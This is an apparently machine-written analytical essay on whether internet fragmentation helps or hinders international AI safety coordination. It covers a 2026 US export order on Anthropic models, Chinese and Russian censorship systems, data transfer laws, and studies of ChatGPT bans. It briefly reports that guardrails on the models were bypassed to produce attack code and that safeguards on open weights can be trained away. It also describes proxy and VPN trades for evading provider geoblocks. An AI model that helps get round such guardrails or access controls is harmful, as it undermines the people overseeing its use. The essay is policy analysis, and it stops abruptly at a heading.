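# Does internet fragmentation help or hinder international coordination on AI safety?

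## What is internet fragmentation, and what does coordination on AI safety involve?

Internet fragmentation, also called the "splinternet", is the division of the internet into parts between which traffic, services or data do not move freely. Governments cause much of it through national internet controls, which filter, block, slow or shut down traffic (as China's Great Firewall does), and through data localization laws, which require companies to store or process data inside a country or limit sending it abroad. Companies add to it by geoblocking, which is refusing to serve users because of their location or nationality. Coordination on AI safety means countries working together to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It includes sharing research, testing AI systems, passing on warnings and agreeing on limits.

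It is unclear whether fragmentation helps or hinders that effort, because a barrier that delays a dangerous AI system may also delay a warning about it. A US government order in June 2026 had something of both effects. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get around the models' safety guardrails and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attack code, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not identify foreign users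 at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban also cut off defenders, including security teams at international partners and AI safety institutes outside the US (government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks). Anthropic had offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. The department revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026). Eighteen days is too short to learn much about the size of either effect.

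### Three kinds of fragmentation

Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a white paper for the World Economic Forum, sorted 28 examples into three kinds.

Technical fragmentation consists of conditions in the underlying infrastructure that keep systems from fully exchanging data packets, or that keep the internet from working the same way at every end point. One example is the incompatibility between the older and newer formats for internet addresses. Governmental fragmentation consists of government policies and actions that constrain or prevent uses of the internet to create, distribute or access information, such as blocking websites and requiring local data storage. Commercial fragmentation consists of business practices that have the same effect, such as geoblocking and "walled gardens". CircleID's *The Fractured Web* describes people in a walled garden as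 still online but inside one company's environment, which makes it hard to leave.

The white paper also distinguishes fragmentation "of" the internet, which affects its physical and logical infrastructure, from fragmentation "on" the internet, which affects what people do over it. Technical fragmentation is mostly the first kind. Governments and companies usually target content and transactions, though their measures sometimes affect the infrastructure too. The June order fits the definition of governmental fragmentation, and Anthropic would have carried it out by geoblocking if it had been able to.

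Drake and colleagues treat fragmentation as a matter of degree, with cases varying in duration, intent, depth and whether they do good or harm. They consider it benign when a company separates itself with a firewall, but malign when a government blocks people who have not consented. Consent is a poor test for AI, because a government that keeps foreigners from using a model capable of attacks imposes a barrier they never agreed to, yet that barrier might make everybody safer.

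### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, who wrote a 2017 book on whether the internet will fragment, thinks the term "internet fragmentation" is misleading. His *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think* explains that the internet is a network of networks, each of which decides whom to connect with and what to let in or out. In that sense the internet has always been fragmented, but all of these networks use the same standards for formatting, addressing and routing data. Iran, Russia and China have tried to develop national internets, but the advantage of being able to reach everyone else has so far prevented any lasting break in compatibility. Mueller expects that to continue.

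On this account, governments are seeking "alignment," meaning that authority over the network matches the borders of their legal authority. In a later keynote, *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Internet Governance Project, 2020), Mueller added that states get some leverage from the internet providers and platforms on their territory, but that open protocols limit their control over what happens once users and suppliers connect.

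Part of this dispute is about words, since Drake and colleagues would classify most of what Mueller calls alignment as governmental fragmentation. For AI safety, the dispute matters because it affects what kind of barrier to expect. If Mueller is right, it is usually physically possible to send a message across a border, and the barriers that matter are rules, which can be selective and change fast. For example, the Commerce Department closed two AI models to the world, exempted chosen partners for one of them two weeks later, and dropped the order four days after that.

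Internet shutdowns are a difficult case for Mueller's argument. A recent one in Iran affected 90 million people, according to Digital Watch's *Policy Network on Internet Fragmentation (PNIF)*. A shutdown stops packets without replacing the protocols, so it does not refute Mueller, though that distinction may not matter to the people who are cut off.

The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum works with a wider framework, which counts fragmented governance and coordination as internet fragmentation. If failed coordination counts as fragmentation, then fragmentation hinders coordination by definition. Restricting the term to traffic, services and data leaves open whether fragmentation helps or hinders coordination.

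### What can cross a border

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large number of examples. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers produce these weights through training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training compute is the computing power used in training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause large-scale harm, such as running cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons.

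Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and users send requests through an app or programming interface, so the developer can watch for misuse and refuse customers from particular countries. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. Bengio and colleagues stress that users can remove the safeguards with a little more training and that nobody can recall the copies.

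A third way capabilities spread is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". This doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, so a developer can copy some of a hosted model's ability through ordinary use.

With these terms in hand, it is possible to separate five layers at which a division can occur:

- **Connectivity**, or whether packets get through at all. Iran's shutdown divided this layer.
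- **Services**, the websites and applications that people reach over the connection, including hosted models. The June order closed two of them.
- **Data**, meaning what users and firms send abroad. In 2025 Germany's federal data protection authority found that the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, unlawfully transferred users' data to China, and asked Apple and Google to remove it, according to the Atlantic Council.
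- **Computing**, the chips and data centres. US export controls aim to keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centres.
- **Models**, the weights themselves as files. A US rule of January 2025 extended export controls to weights, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

Chips belong on the list, though they are not strictly part of the internet, because people reach most large-scale computing over a network, and a state with sovereign compute (AI computing capacity under its own legal, physical or technical control) can decide who uses it.

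A country can restrict one layer of technology while leaving another open. Regulators object to DeepSeek's app because it sends what people type to China, but the Atlantic Council points out that an open model running on a user's own hardware sends no data anywhere. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) generalizes this point, predicting a real split in hardware but a porous one in models. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, whereas capabilities spread through downloads and distillation. The commentary bases this prediction on how the technology works and offers no measurements.

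Legal rules do not always follow the division between layers. In June the Commerce Department treated remote use of a hosted model as an export. Mayer Brown notes that the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to cloud software in its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014.

### Four tasks of coordination

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes collaboration, the joint pursuit of a goal, from coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU coordinated in this narrow sense when they signed a statement of shared intent in Seoul. An example of collaboration is the American and British safety institutes' joint testing of a model. The everyday meaning of "coordination" includes both, and in that broad sense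 it involves four tasks.

Sharing research depends mainly on the service and data layers, because papers, code and test data move through websites and code repositories. It also depends on the model layer, because researchers need models to experiment on, and open weights let people outside the big developers do so. Some of what is shared can be harmful. For example, Bucknall and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its training, also improved performance. A barrier to sharing that research would have held back both the safeguard and the capability.

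**Testing models together.** The service layer is decisive here because testers need access to the model, and only the developer can grant access to a hosted one. Tests for chemical or biological abilities also touch on national secrets, which makes governments reluctant even when the connection works. There are obstacles besides national borders. In September 2026, long after the June order had ended, the UK institute did not get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, although it had just tested a new OpenAI model.

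**Warning of incidents.** An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, including by acting without authorization. An incident channel is an agreed line by which one government warns another of a serious incident. It needs almost nothing from the internet beyond connectivity, and a telephone would do. The data layer matters when the receiving government wants evidence, such as system logs containing personal information. Governments also need a shared idea of what counts as an incident, which Bucknall and colleagues propose as a subject for cooperation, and a willingness to warn each other, and these are harder to secure. Willingness was a source of tension in the summer of 2026. Yoo reported in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (2026) that delegates from national safety institutes, meeting in Seoul, asked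 for earlier access to US government information before Washington took another step like the June order.

**Agreeing on limits and checking them.** Ministers can agree on limits in person, without a network, but checking them depends on the computing and model layers. Inspectors might confirm how much computing a developer used for a training run, or that a given model came from a given dataset. These checks confirm or refute a claim that somebody has already made, whereas testing looks for unknown abilities. Bucknall and colleagues think joint work on such methods would make each side more willing to trust them and would help the methods run on everyone's hardware. Two separate chip industries would make that compatibility harder to achieve, although some proposals do not depend on the type of chip.

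The same researchers rate verification methods and shared protocols as easier for rivals to cooperate on than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure, because these give away less. If that is right, rivals have reasons besides fragmentation to avoid joint evaluations, the task that most needs open services. The rating is based on reasoning about risks, not on a record of attempts.

### A yardstick, and the problem of rivalry

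Fragmentation helps if it delays the arrival of a dangerous capability in other countries by more than it delays the safeguards or agreements that would contain that capability there.

Suppose, for illustration, that a block keeps an attack-capable model from other countries for six months and delays the matching defensive tools by two. Defenders gain four months. But if a foreign developer distils the same capability within one month, the defensive tools still arrive two months late, and defenders end up a month worse off than without the block.

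The comparison is crude. A delayed agreement may never be signed, which would make *S* very large. A barrier may also push a rival to build its own capability sooner, which would shrink *C* and could even turn it negative. Openness has risks too. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint safety work can advance a rival's capabilities or give it a chance to plant a backdoor. Chatham House's assessment of the June order implies a small *C* and a real *S*. Its experts expect that controls will not fully prevent the spread of such models, and that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the shared evidence needed in a crisis. They may well be right, but they measured neither quantity in their short comment, which was published two days after the order ended.

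Political rivalry can cause both internet fragmentation and failed coordination, so measuring the two would not be enough to show whether one causes the other. Governments that distrust each other put up barriers, and they also decline to sign agreements or pass on warnings. Hiebert (2026), in *The Splinternet Has Arrived*, warns that rival digital blocs risk aggravating the world's collective problems. They may, or they may equally be a symptom of a rivalry that aggravates those problems anyway. Brookings' *The consequences of a fragmenting, less global internet* describes internet fragmentation as both a driver and a reflection of a fragmenting world order, and the Internet Governance Forum likewise links digital sovereignty measures to rising geopolitical tension. Causation could even run the other way, if governments that fail to agree on a risk put up barriers instead. So if countries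 with the strictest internet controls turned out to join the fewest AI agreements, that would be weak evidence that the controls hinder coordination, because rivalry would produce the same pattern even if the controls had no effect.

Some cases avoid this problem better than others. The Commerce Department's legal grounds for the June order included the danger posed by military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also shut out the EU and allied safety institutes. Rivalry with China does not explain why testers in friendly countries lost access, so the trouble they reported is closer to an effect of the barrier itself. Cooperation between rivals is also informative. In the early 1960s, when no computer network connected the two countries, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonation.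 American and Chinese researchers have written more papers together, including some on AI safety, than researchers from any other pair of countries, while official contact between their governments on AI has been much more limited.

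## How divided are networks, data and AI services in 2026?

China filters its links with the rest of the world, but Chinese and American researchers can still write papers together because most of the network between their countries works most of the time. Connections are worse in Russia, which has begun cutting off whole regions, and in Iran, which was largely offline for much of the first half of 2026. Many countries have rules on sending data abroad and apply them even to friendly countries. The main American AI services refuse users in China, Russia and Iran. Governments and companies designed the barriers around AI services with AI in mind, but nearly all the other barriers are older or serve another purpose, such as censorship or privacy, and affect AI unintentionally.

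### China's filter at the border

The Great Firewall is a set of filtering devices that sit mostly where Chinese networks meet foreign ones, so traffic that stays inside the country does not pass through them. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib et al., 2025) describes the methods the firewall combines.

When someone in China tries to open a banned website, the browser first looks up the site's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The firewall detects the request and injects a forged reply with a wrong address. If the browser has the right address anyway, the firewall may block traffic to it. The firewall can also inspect the connection itself. Most web traffic is encrypted, but the browser's opening message usually carries the site's name in plain text. If that name is on the blocklist, the firewall sends forged "reset" packets to both ends, which closes the connection. Many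 people try to get around these blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts their traffic and sends it through a server elsewhere. The firewall looks for patterns typical of such tools and sends test messages to suspicious servers.

In July 2024 Wu and colleagues tried to reach 10,000 of the world's most popular web domains from servers in seven Chinese cities. The firewall blocked about 479 of them. When the researchers tested from the United States into China, it blocked only 411. The 68 domains blocked only from inside China include google.com and docker.com. Docker packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, and researchers often use it to distribute tests of AI models. The censors probably did not block it with AI safety in mind. The count understates what Chinese users lose, since Google counts as only one of the 10,000 domains, and the researchers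 tested from commercial data centres, not from homes.

Some filtering now happens inside China too. Since August 2023, Henan, the country's third most populous province, has had its own firewall, which inspects traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other parts of China. Over about nine months of testing, Wu and colleagues found that it had blocked 4.2 million domains in total, more than five times as many as the national firewall, partly because it blocked whole categories, such as all addresses ending in .com.au. They found nothing similar in the six other places they tested.

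The firewall also affects people outside China. Its forged replies contaminate DNS servers abroad, including Google's and Cloudflare's, according to *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025). On 20 August 2025, for 74 minutes after midnight in Beijing, it broke every connection between China and the rest of the world on port 443, which carries most encrypted web traffic. Wu (2025) found in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* that other common ports kept working, including the one used for remote login. An error or a test would explain the block about equally well.

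Besides filtering the internet, Chinese authorities place legal duties on domestic platforms and internet providers, according to IANS's *Internet censorship deepens in China as universities tighten surveillance of students* (2026). The universities it describes employ many of the people foreign AI researchers would want to work with.

### Russia's filter inside the networks

Russia built its system later and put it in a different place. In 2018 the authorities blocked internet addresses in bulk to try to cut off the messaging app Telegram. This disrupted the Microsoft Store and the PlayStation Network, but Telegram kept working, according to *Access Denied* (2026), a report by ACF, the foundation that opposition politician Alexei Navalny created. The Sovereign Internet Law took effect in November 2019.

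Under the law, the regulator Roskomnadzor runs a control centre that can take over the management of Russian networks when it sees a threat to their stability, security or integrity. Every telecoms operator must also install equipment that lets Roskomnadzor filter traffic as it likes, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). Human Rights Watch says the government's stated reason was the risk that others would disconnect Russia from the global internet.

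Russia's internet developed with too many foreign connections for filtering at the border to be practical, so the state put filters inside providers' networks, close to users. ACF cites measurements showing more than a million Russian devices behind at least one of these filters, with 70% of the filters within two network steps of the user. The state can therefore interfere with traffic that never leaves the country, which the Great Firewall mostly cannot do.

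The authorities have used these powers much more since 2024. They slowed YouTube, cutting its traffic by 80% by February 2025, and had partly blocked WhatsApp and Telegram by that October, according to *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025) by OSW, a Polish research institute. By June 2026 Russians needed a VPN to use WhatsApp, and Roskomnadzor had restricted hundreds of VPNs, according to The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026). The government has budgeted a record 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering over the next three years.

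Since 2025 the FSB, Russia's security service, has ordered telecoms companies to shut down mobile internet for days at a time in parts of the country, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. An outage in Moscow in March 2026 lasted nearly three weeks. Parliament has also passed a bill on cutting off access at the FSB's demand. The final text dropped any requirement for a security reason, according to Statement's *Kremlin tightens grip on the internet*.

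During many of these shutdowns, people can still reach websites on a government-approved list. dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) describes this as a change of principle, because the authorities used to block particular sites and now increasingly restrict the connection by default and let approved services through. The government also supervises the approved sites. In August 2026 the Digital Development Ministry began acting against those that carried banned material, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026).

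Amnezia, a VPN provider, recorded 80 internet disruptions in 36 Russian regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026 (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). Amnezia has an interest in the subject, and its count includes disruptions ranging from a few hours of slow loading to outages of two or three days. It found that they mostly affected mobile connections and often left fixed lines alone. A university or company on a fixed line would probably stay online through most of them, though Amnezia expects the restrictions to spread to fixed lines.

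In October, Russia's Digital Development Ministry was considering going further by sending all foreign traffic through the state's filters and capping how much of it each person can use, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs*. The ministry said it was too early to know which measures would be in the bill.

### National shutdowns

Iran has gone furthest in separating its network from the global internet. Hiebert writes that at the start of 2026 the authorities responded to mass protests with one of Iran's longest and most complete national internet blackouts, and began restoring access piecemeal only in late May. Iranians were left with the National Information Network, a domestic system with a small set of apps, government pages, banking and health services. A senior official has said that Iran imported Chinese technology to improve its censorship.

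Access Now, a digital rights group, publishes the most widely used count of internet shutdowns. In its report *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95, India 65, Pakistan 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. At the end of the year, 75 shutdowns were ongoing.

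The number of shutdowns is a poor measure of how divided the internet is. It includes blocks on single platforms as well as full blackouts, and it gives a local cut in one Indian district the same weight as a national one in Iran. Access Now counted 19 in Russia in all of 2025, while Amnezia counted 80 there in five weeks of 2026. Russia has probably cut more connections this year, but the two groups are probably also counting different things. In January, UN Geneva (2026) reported a UNESCO warning that the trend had continued into 2026.

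Outside parties can also shut down internet access in a country or territory. Access Now counted 18 such cases in 2025, in seven countries and territories including Ukraine, Russia and Palestine. Governments and armed groups also cut satellite internet service 14 times, up from four in 2024, which matters for any plan to use satellites as a backup in a crisis.

### Rules on sending data abroad

Data localization laws do not alter the network itself. Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI* that foreigners may still be able to access and manage data that must stay in the country. They use "data sovereignty" only for full control over the data and over the technology that stores and processes it.

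China restricts data transfers abroad mainly through three laws. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power, finance and telecoms systems, to store in China the personal information and "important data" they collect there. They must pass a government security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 extended controls on important data to other organizations. Data is "important", roughly, if a leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. The same law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, a company that wants to send personal information abroad must pass the security assessment, sign a standard contract with the recipient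 or obtain a certificate.

Beijing eased these rules in March 2024. A company that sends ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a year no longer needs any of those three procedures. For between 100,000 and a million people, a contract or certificate is enough. For more than a million people, or for sensitive information about 10,000 or more, the assessment is still required. Companies may also assume that their data is not "important" unless a regulator has told them or publicly announced that it is. Emergency transfers needed to protect someone's life, health or property are exempt, which could matter for a warning about an AI incident.

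Russia's rule is older and simpler. Since 2015, anyone who collects Russian citizens' personal data has had to record and store it in databases in Russia, though a copy could then go abroad. An amendment in force since July 2025 prohibits collecting the data in a foreign database.

The United States had few limits of this kind until April 2025, when a Justice Department rule took effect that restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The threshold for "bulk" is 100 people for human genomes, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial records, and 100,000 for basic identifiers such as names linked to device numbers. The rule prohibits selling such data to buyers in those countries and sets security conditions on hiring, investment and supplier contracts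 that would give them access. It applies even if names are removed or the data is encrypted. Published papers and most federally funded research are exempt.

AI was part of the reason for the American rule. The 2024 executive order behind it warned that hostile governments could use AI to analyse bulk data for espionage and blackmail. The Chinese and Russian storage rules predate ChatGPT, as does the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018.

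The GDPR does not generally require personal data to be stored in the EU, but it restricts transfers abroad. Data may go to destinations that the European Commission has decided protect it adequately, such as Japan and American companies that join a special framework. The Commission has made no such decision for China or Russia, so senders must provide their own safeguards, usually through standard contract clauses. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. Remote access counted as a transfer, just as remote use of a model counted as an export under the American order of June 2026.

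Published counts of localization measures are out of date. A 2021 study by Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found 144 measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries in 2017. Its count includes rules that make transfers so difficult that companies keep data in the country. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, counted only explicit requirements to store or process data domestically and found 100 measures in 40 countries in early 2023. Even the OECD count is nearly four years old, and neither count covers the American rule.

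### Which AI services are available where

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have for years left mainland China, Russia, Iran and North Korea off their published lists of supported countries. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API requests from unsupported places, including China. In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing service to any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in an unsupported country. Under that rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore lost access regardless of where its staff worked.

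China also restricts access to foreign AI services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require anyone who offers such a service to the Chinese public to follow content rules, and to pass a security assessment if the service could shape public opinion. Regulators can have a foreign service blocked if it does not comply, and they have not approved ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The measures do not apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use AI without offering it to the public.

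In Russia, by contrast, the barrier to foreign AI services comes largely from the providers. Russian operators recently began blocking banned websites for people who use foreign SIM cards, a group experts estimate at about half a million. These people could still reach foreign AI platforms that had voluntarily withdrawn from Russia, according to Telecompaper's *Russia blocks access to banned websites using foreign SIMs*. This is probably because a roaming phone usually connects through its home network, so it appears to the AI company to be in, say, Kazakhstan.

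In the opposite direction, several governments have restricted the Chinese model DeepSeek, mostly in the weeks after it became popular in January 2025.

| Place | What is restricted | Who restricts it |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Both the providers and the Chinese government |
| Russia, Iran, North Korea | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | The providers |
| Italy | DeepSeek's app, since January 2025 | Data protection authority |
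| South Korea | New downloads of DeepSeek's app, February to April 2025 | Data protection authority |
| Germany | DeepSeek's app (a request to Apple and Google in June 2025) | Data protection authority |
| Taiwan, Australia, Czech Republic | DeepSeek on government systems, since 2025 | National governments |
| United States | DeepSeek on government devices at the Navy, NASA and in several states | Federal agencies and state governments |

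The restrictions on DeepSeek are much weaker than those on American models in China. Most cover only civil servants' devices, and the European and Korean regulators objected to how the app handles personal data, not to what the model can do. People in all of these places can still download DeepSeek's weights. Hiebert reports that Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in worldwide popularity by late 2025.

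Some gaps in service exist between allies. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under a licence that excluded developers based in the EU, after it had complained about uncertainty over European rules. Regulation can therefore lead a company to keep a model out of an allied market without any government ordering a block.

### What still connects

Undersea cables carry about 99% of data traffic between continents. American officials have opposed new direct cables to Hong Kong since 2020, and companies have rerouted several of them, but older cables still run between China and the United States.

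The shared protocols are still in place too. Mueller, quoted by Hiebert, says the governance of the DNS and the regional registries that hand out internet addresses has stayed global, and thinks this is connected to the fact that governments do not run them. Even censorship relies on shared protocols, since the Great Firewall's forged DNS replies work because Chinese computers look up addresses in the same way as everyone else's.

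Domestic and foreign traffic are also hard to separate. A Russian website may load its fonts, images or videos from abroad, and data travelling between two points in Russia may pass through a foreign node. Meduza notes that under a cap on foreign traffic, some visits to Russian sites could count as foreign, even for people who never use a VPN.

The sites that researchers use are mostly open. People in mainland China can normally reach the preprint servers where most AI papers first appear, and can usually reach GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Since 2023 they have needed a VPN to reach Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, though Chinese mirrors carry many of the same files. The block on Hugging Face uses DNS tampering and blocklists that were in place long before anyone shared language models.

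Trade ties the AI industries together as well. Singh and Sengupta point out that American companies design most advanced AI chips, while factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. They also note that the United States buys critical minerals for chips abroad, China relies on American semiconductor technology, and the EU relies on American cloud providers. Governments are trying to reduce each of these dependencies, partly through national computing programs. Singh and Sengupta doubt that any country can eliminate them all, and they describe control over AI as a matter of degree, with each government choosing which foreign suppliers it can accept.

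## What do border controls on the internet stop in practice?

Blocks on foreign AI services mostly stop people who choose to comply. Scientists in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT used it at least as much as scientists elsewhere. When Italy banned it for four weeks in 2023, Italians were looking for ways around the ban by the first working day. Both findings concern ordinary uses of early models, so they are better evidence of how easily people get around a block than of whether it would keep a dangerous capability from an attacker. The American order of June 2026 blocked too many people, because Anthropic could keep foreigners out of two models only by keeping everyone out. Whether cutting off whole networks would contain an attack that spreads by itself is a separate question.

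### ChatGPT in countries without ChatGPT

Low use of a foreign service does not prove that a block works, because people may not want the service. In *Does the Great Firewall really isolate the Chinese?*, Taneja and Wu (2013) studied which of the world's 1,000 most visited websites shared visitors. The sites clustered by language and geography, and the Chinese cluster was no more isolated than the others. They concluded that language and culture explained Chinese users' choice of sites better than the Great Firewall did. ChatGPT is a better test of blocking, because scientists everywhere have to write in English and many would like help with it.

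In ChatGPT's early months, new users needed an internet address and a phone number in a country that OpenAI supported, which ruled out China, Russia and Iran. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examines whether this kept scientists in those countries from using ChatGPT, by looking for traces of it in their writing. Early versions overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers asked ChatGPT to polish abstracts that scientists had posted before its release on 30 November 2022, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions. They used 5,000 originals from the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv, and 20,000 from arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. The classifier outperformed two commercial detectors, including on 70 journal papers whose authors had declared that they used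 AI.

They then ran the classifier on preprints posted up to March 2024. By August 2023, about 12.6% of abstracts showed signs of ChatGPT use. The share was about 22% for preprints from China and 11% for those from countries with legal access. The paper reports that use was 7.7% higher overall in restricted countries, which probably means percentage points, since its regressions give 7.9 points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv. The version published in *Quantitative Science Studies* in 2025 gives the same 12.6% and 7.7% in its abstract, which Price (2025) reproduced in *Journal Article*.

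A block might still have delayed people. A delay would be easiest to see in the first ten weeks, because ChatGPT had no major public rival until February 2023. In biology and medicine, there was no difference between countries with and without access. On arXiv, use was 2.1 points lower in the restricted countries, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of that gap is probably classifier error, because the share of papers flagged by the classifier was already 1.7 points lower for the restricted countries in arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. So if the block delayed scientists, the delay was a matter of weeks and too slight for this method to detect.

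Demand is harder to account for, because Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT so much that even more of them would have used it without the block. Bao and colleagues tested this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use did not differ significantly between restricted and unrestricted countries in the first ten weeks, and it was 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones over the whole period. This is some evidence against the demand explanation, but it assumes that scientists in those countries wanted ChatGPT about equally, and Chinese scientists may be under more pressure to publish in English. The whole period also includes seven months after August 2023 when the Chinese public could legally use Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot. The classifier may not distinguish Ernie Bot's prose from ChatGPT's, though the gap in the August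 figures appeared before those months.

The study by Bao and colleagues cannot show whether a block would hinder dangerous use. Polishing an abstract takes one short request, which a scientist can make on a colleague's account. Running a cyberattack or copying a model's abilities by distillation usually takes many requests, which gives the provider more chances to notice. But an attacker has a stronger motive to get access than a scientist who wants help with clumsy English. The researchers counted papers with signs of ChatGPT and did not measure how heavily scientists used it, so their data cannot show which of these differences matters more. They add that scientists may be better than most people at finding workarounds.

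### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to them. Because the block was sudden, two economists could use it to measure how it affected programmers. They compared the change in public GitHub activity among Italian users with the change among users in neighbouring countries, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as the approach of Easter.

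In the first version of *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a user published a finished software release on a given day, which averages about 2.4% and fell by 1.2 percentage points. Only users who listed a company or other organization on their profile showed the fall, and their total activity on GitHub did not change measurably.

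Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and finds no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems. The economists suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it gave them code with errors they could not easily spot.

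Neither version is strong evidence of how much a ban would hurt programmers today. Coding models are much better than they were in early 2023, so losing them would probably do more harm now. The ban was also partial, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout.

The evidence on circumvention carries over better. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were about 52 points higher than the economists predicted from other EU countries, on Google's scale of search interest, which peaks at 100. Over the week, they averaged about 21 points higher. Italian use of bridges to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9%. Bridges are unlisted entry points that are harder for a firewall to detect. People looked for ways around the ban and some evidently found one, though the economists had no daily data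 on VPN use.

They also point out that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their own devices and networks, so a ban restricts programmers more at the office than at home. This probably matters more for AI safety than any of the output figures. A government testing institute, a university laboratory or a bank's security team will usually respect a block, because it has lawyers and a reputation to lose. A criminal group has neither constraint, so a block that is easy to get around can delay defenders more than attackers.

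### How providers decide whom to refuse

A provider that refuses users by country has to infer who or where they are. Bao and colleagues describe the trade that developed to get around OpenAI's early checks. Sellers offered approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable internet addresses, and intermediaries ran proxy servers that forwarded requests to OpenAI so that they appeared to come from a permitted country.

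In July 2024 OpenAI tightened its controls on the API, the interface through which other software sends requests to its models, after repeatedly detecting traffic from China. The preprints that Bao and colleagues analysed end four months earlier, so their results do not cover the tighter controls. The change probably affected companies more than individuals, because a student can make do with a borrowed account that may stop working, while a firm that has built a product on the API needs reliable access.

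Anthropic's September 2025 rule excludes companies majority-owned by firms in unsupported countries. A VPN can disguise a customer's location, but it doesn't change who owns the customer. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to know who its customers' owners are, which is easier to find out for a large firm that signs a contract than for someone who pays by card and never mentions an employer. Customers can also reach Anthropic's models through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the rule depends partly on what those companies know about their customers.

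Both measures make large, steady use from China harder to hide and more expensive. This may help even if small users still get in, because many of the more worrying uses are large and steady.

### Two models and every foreign national

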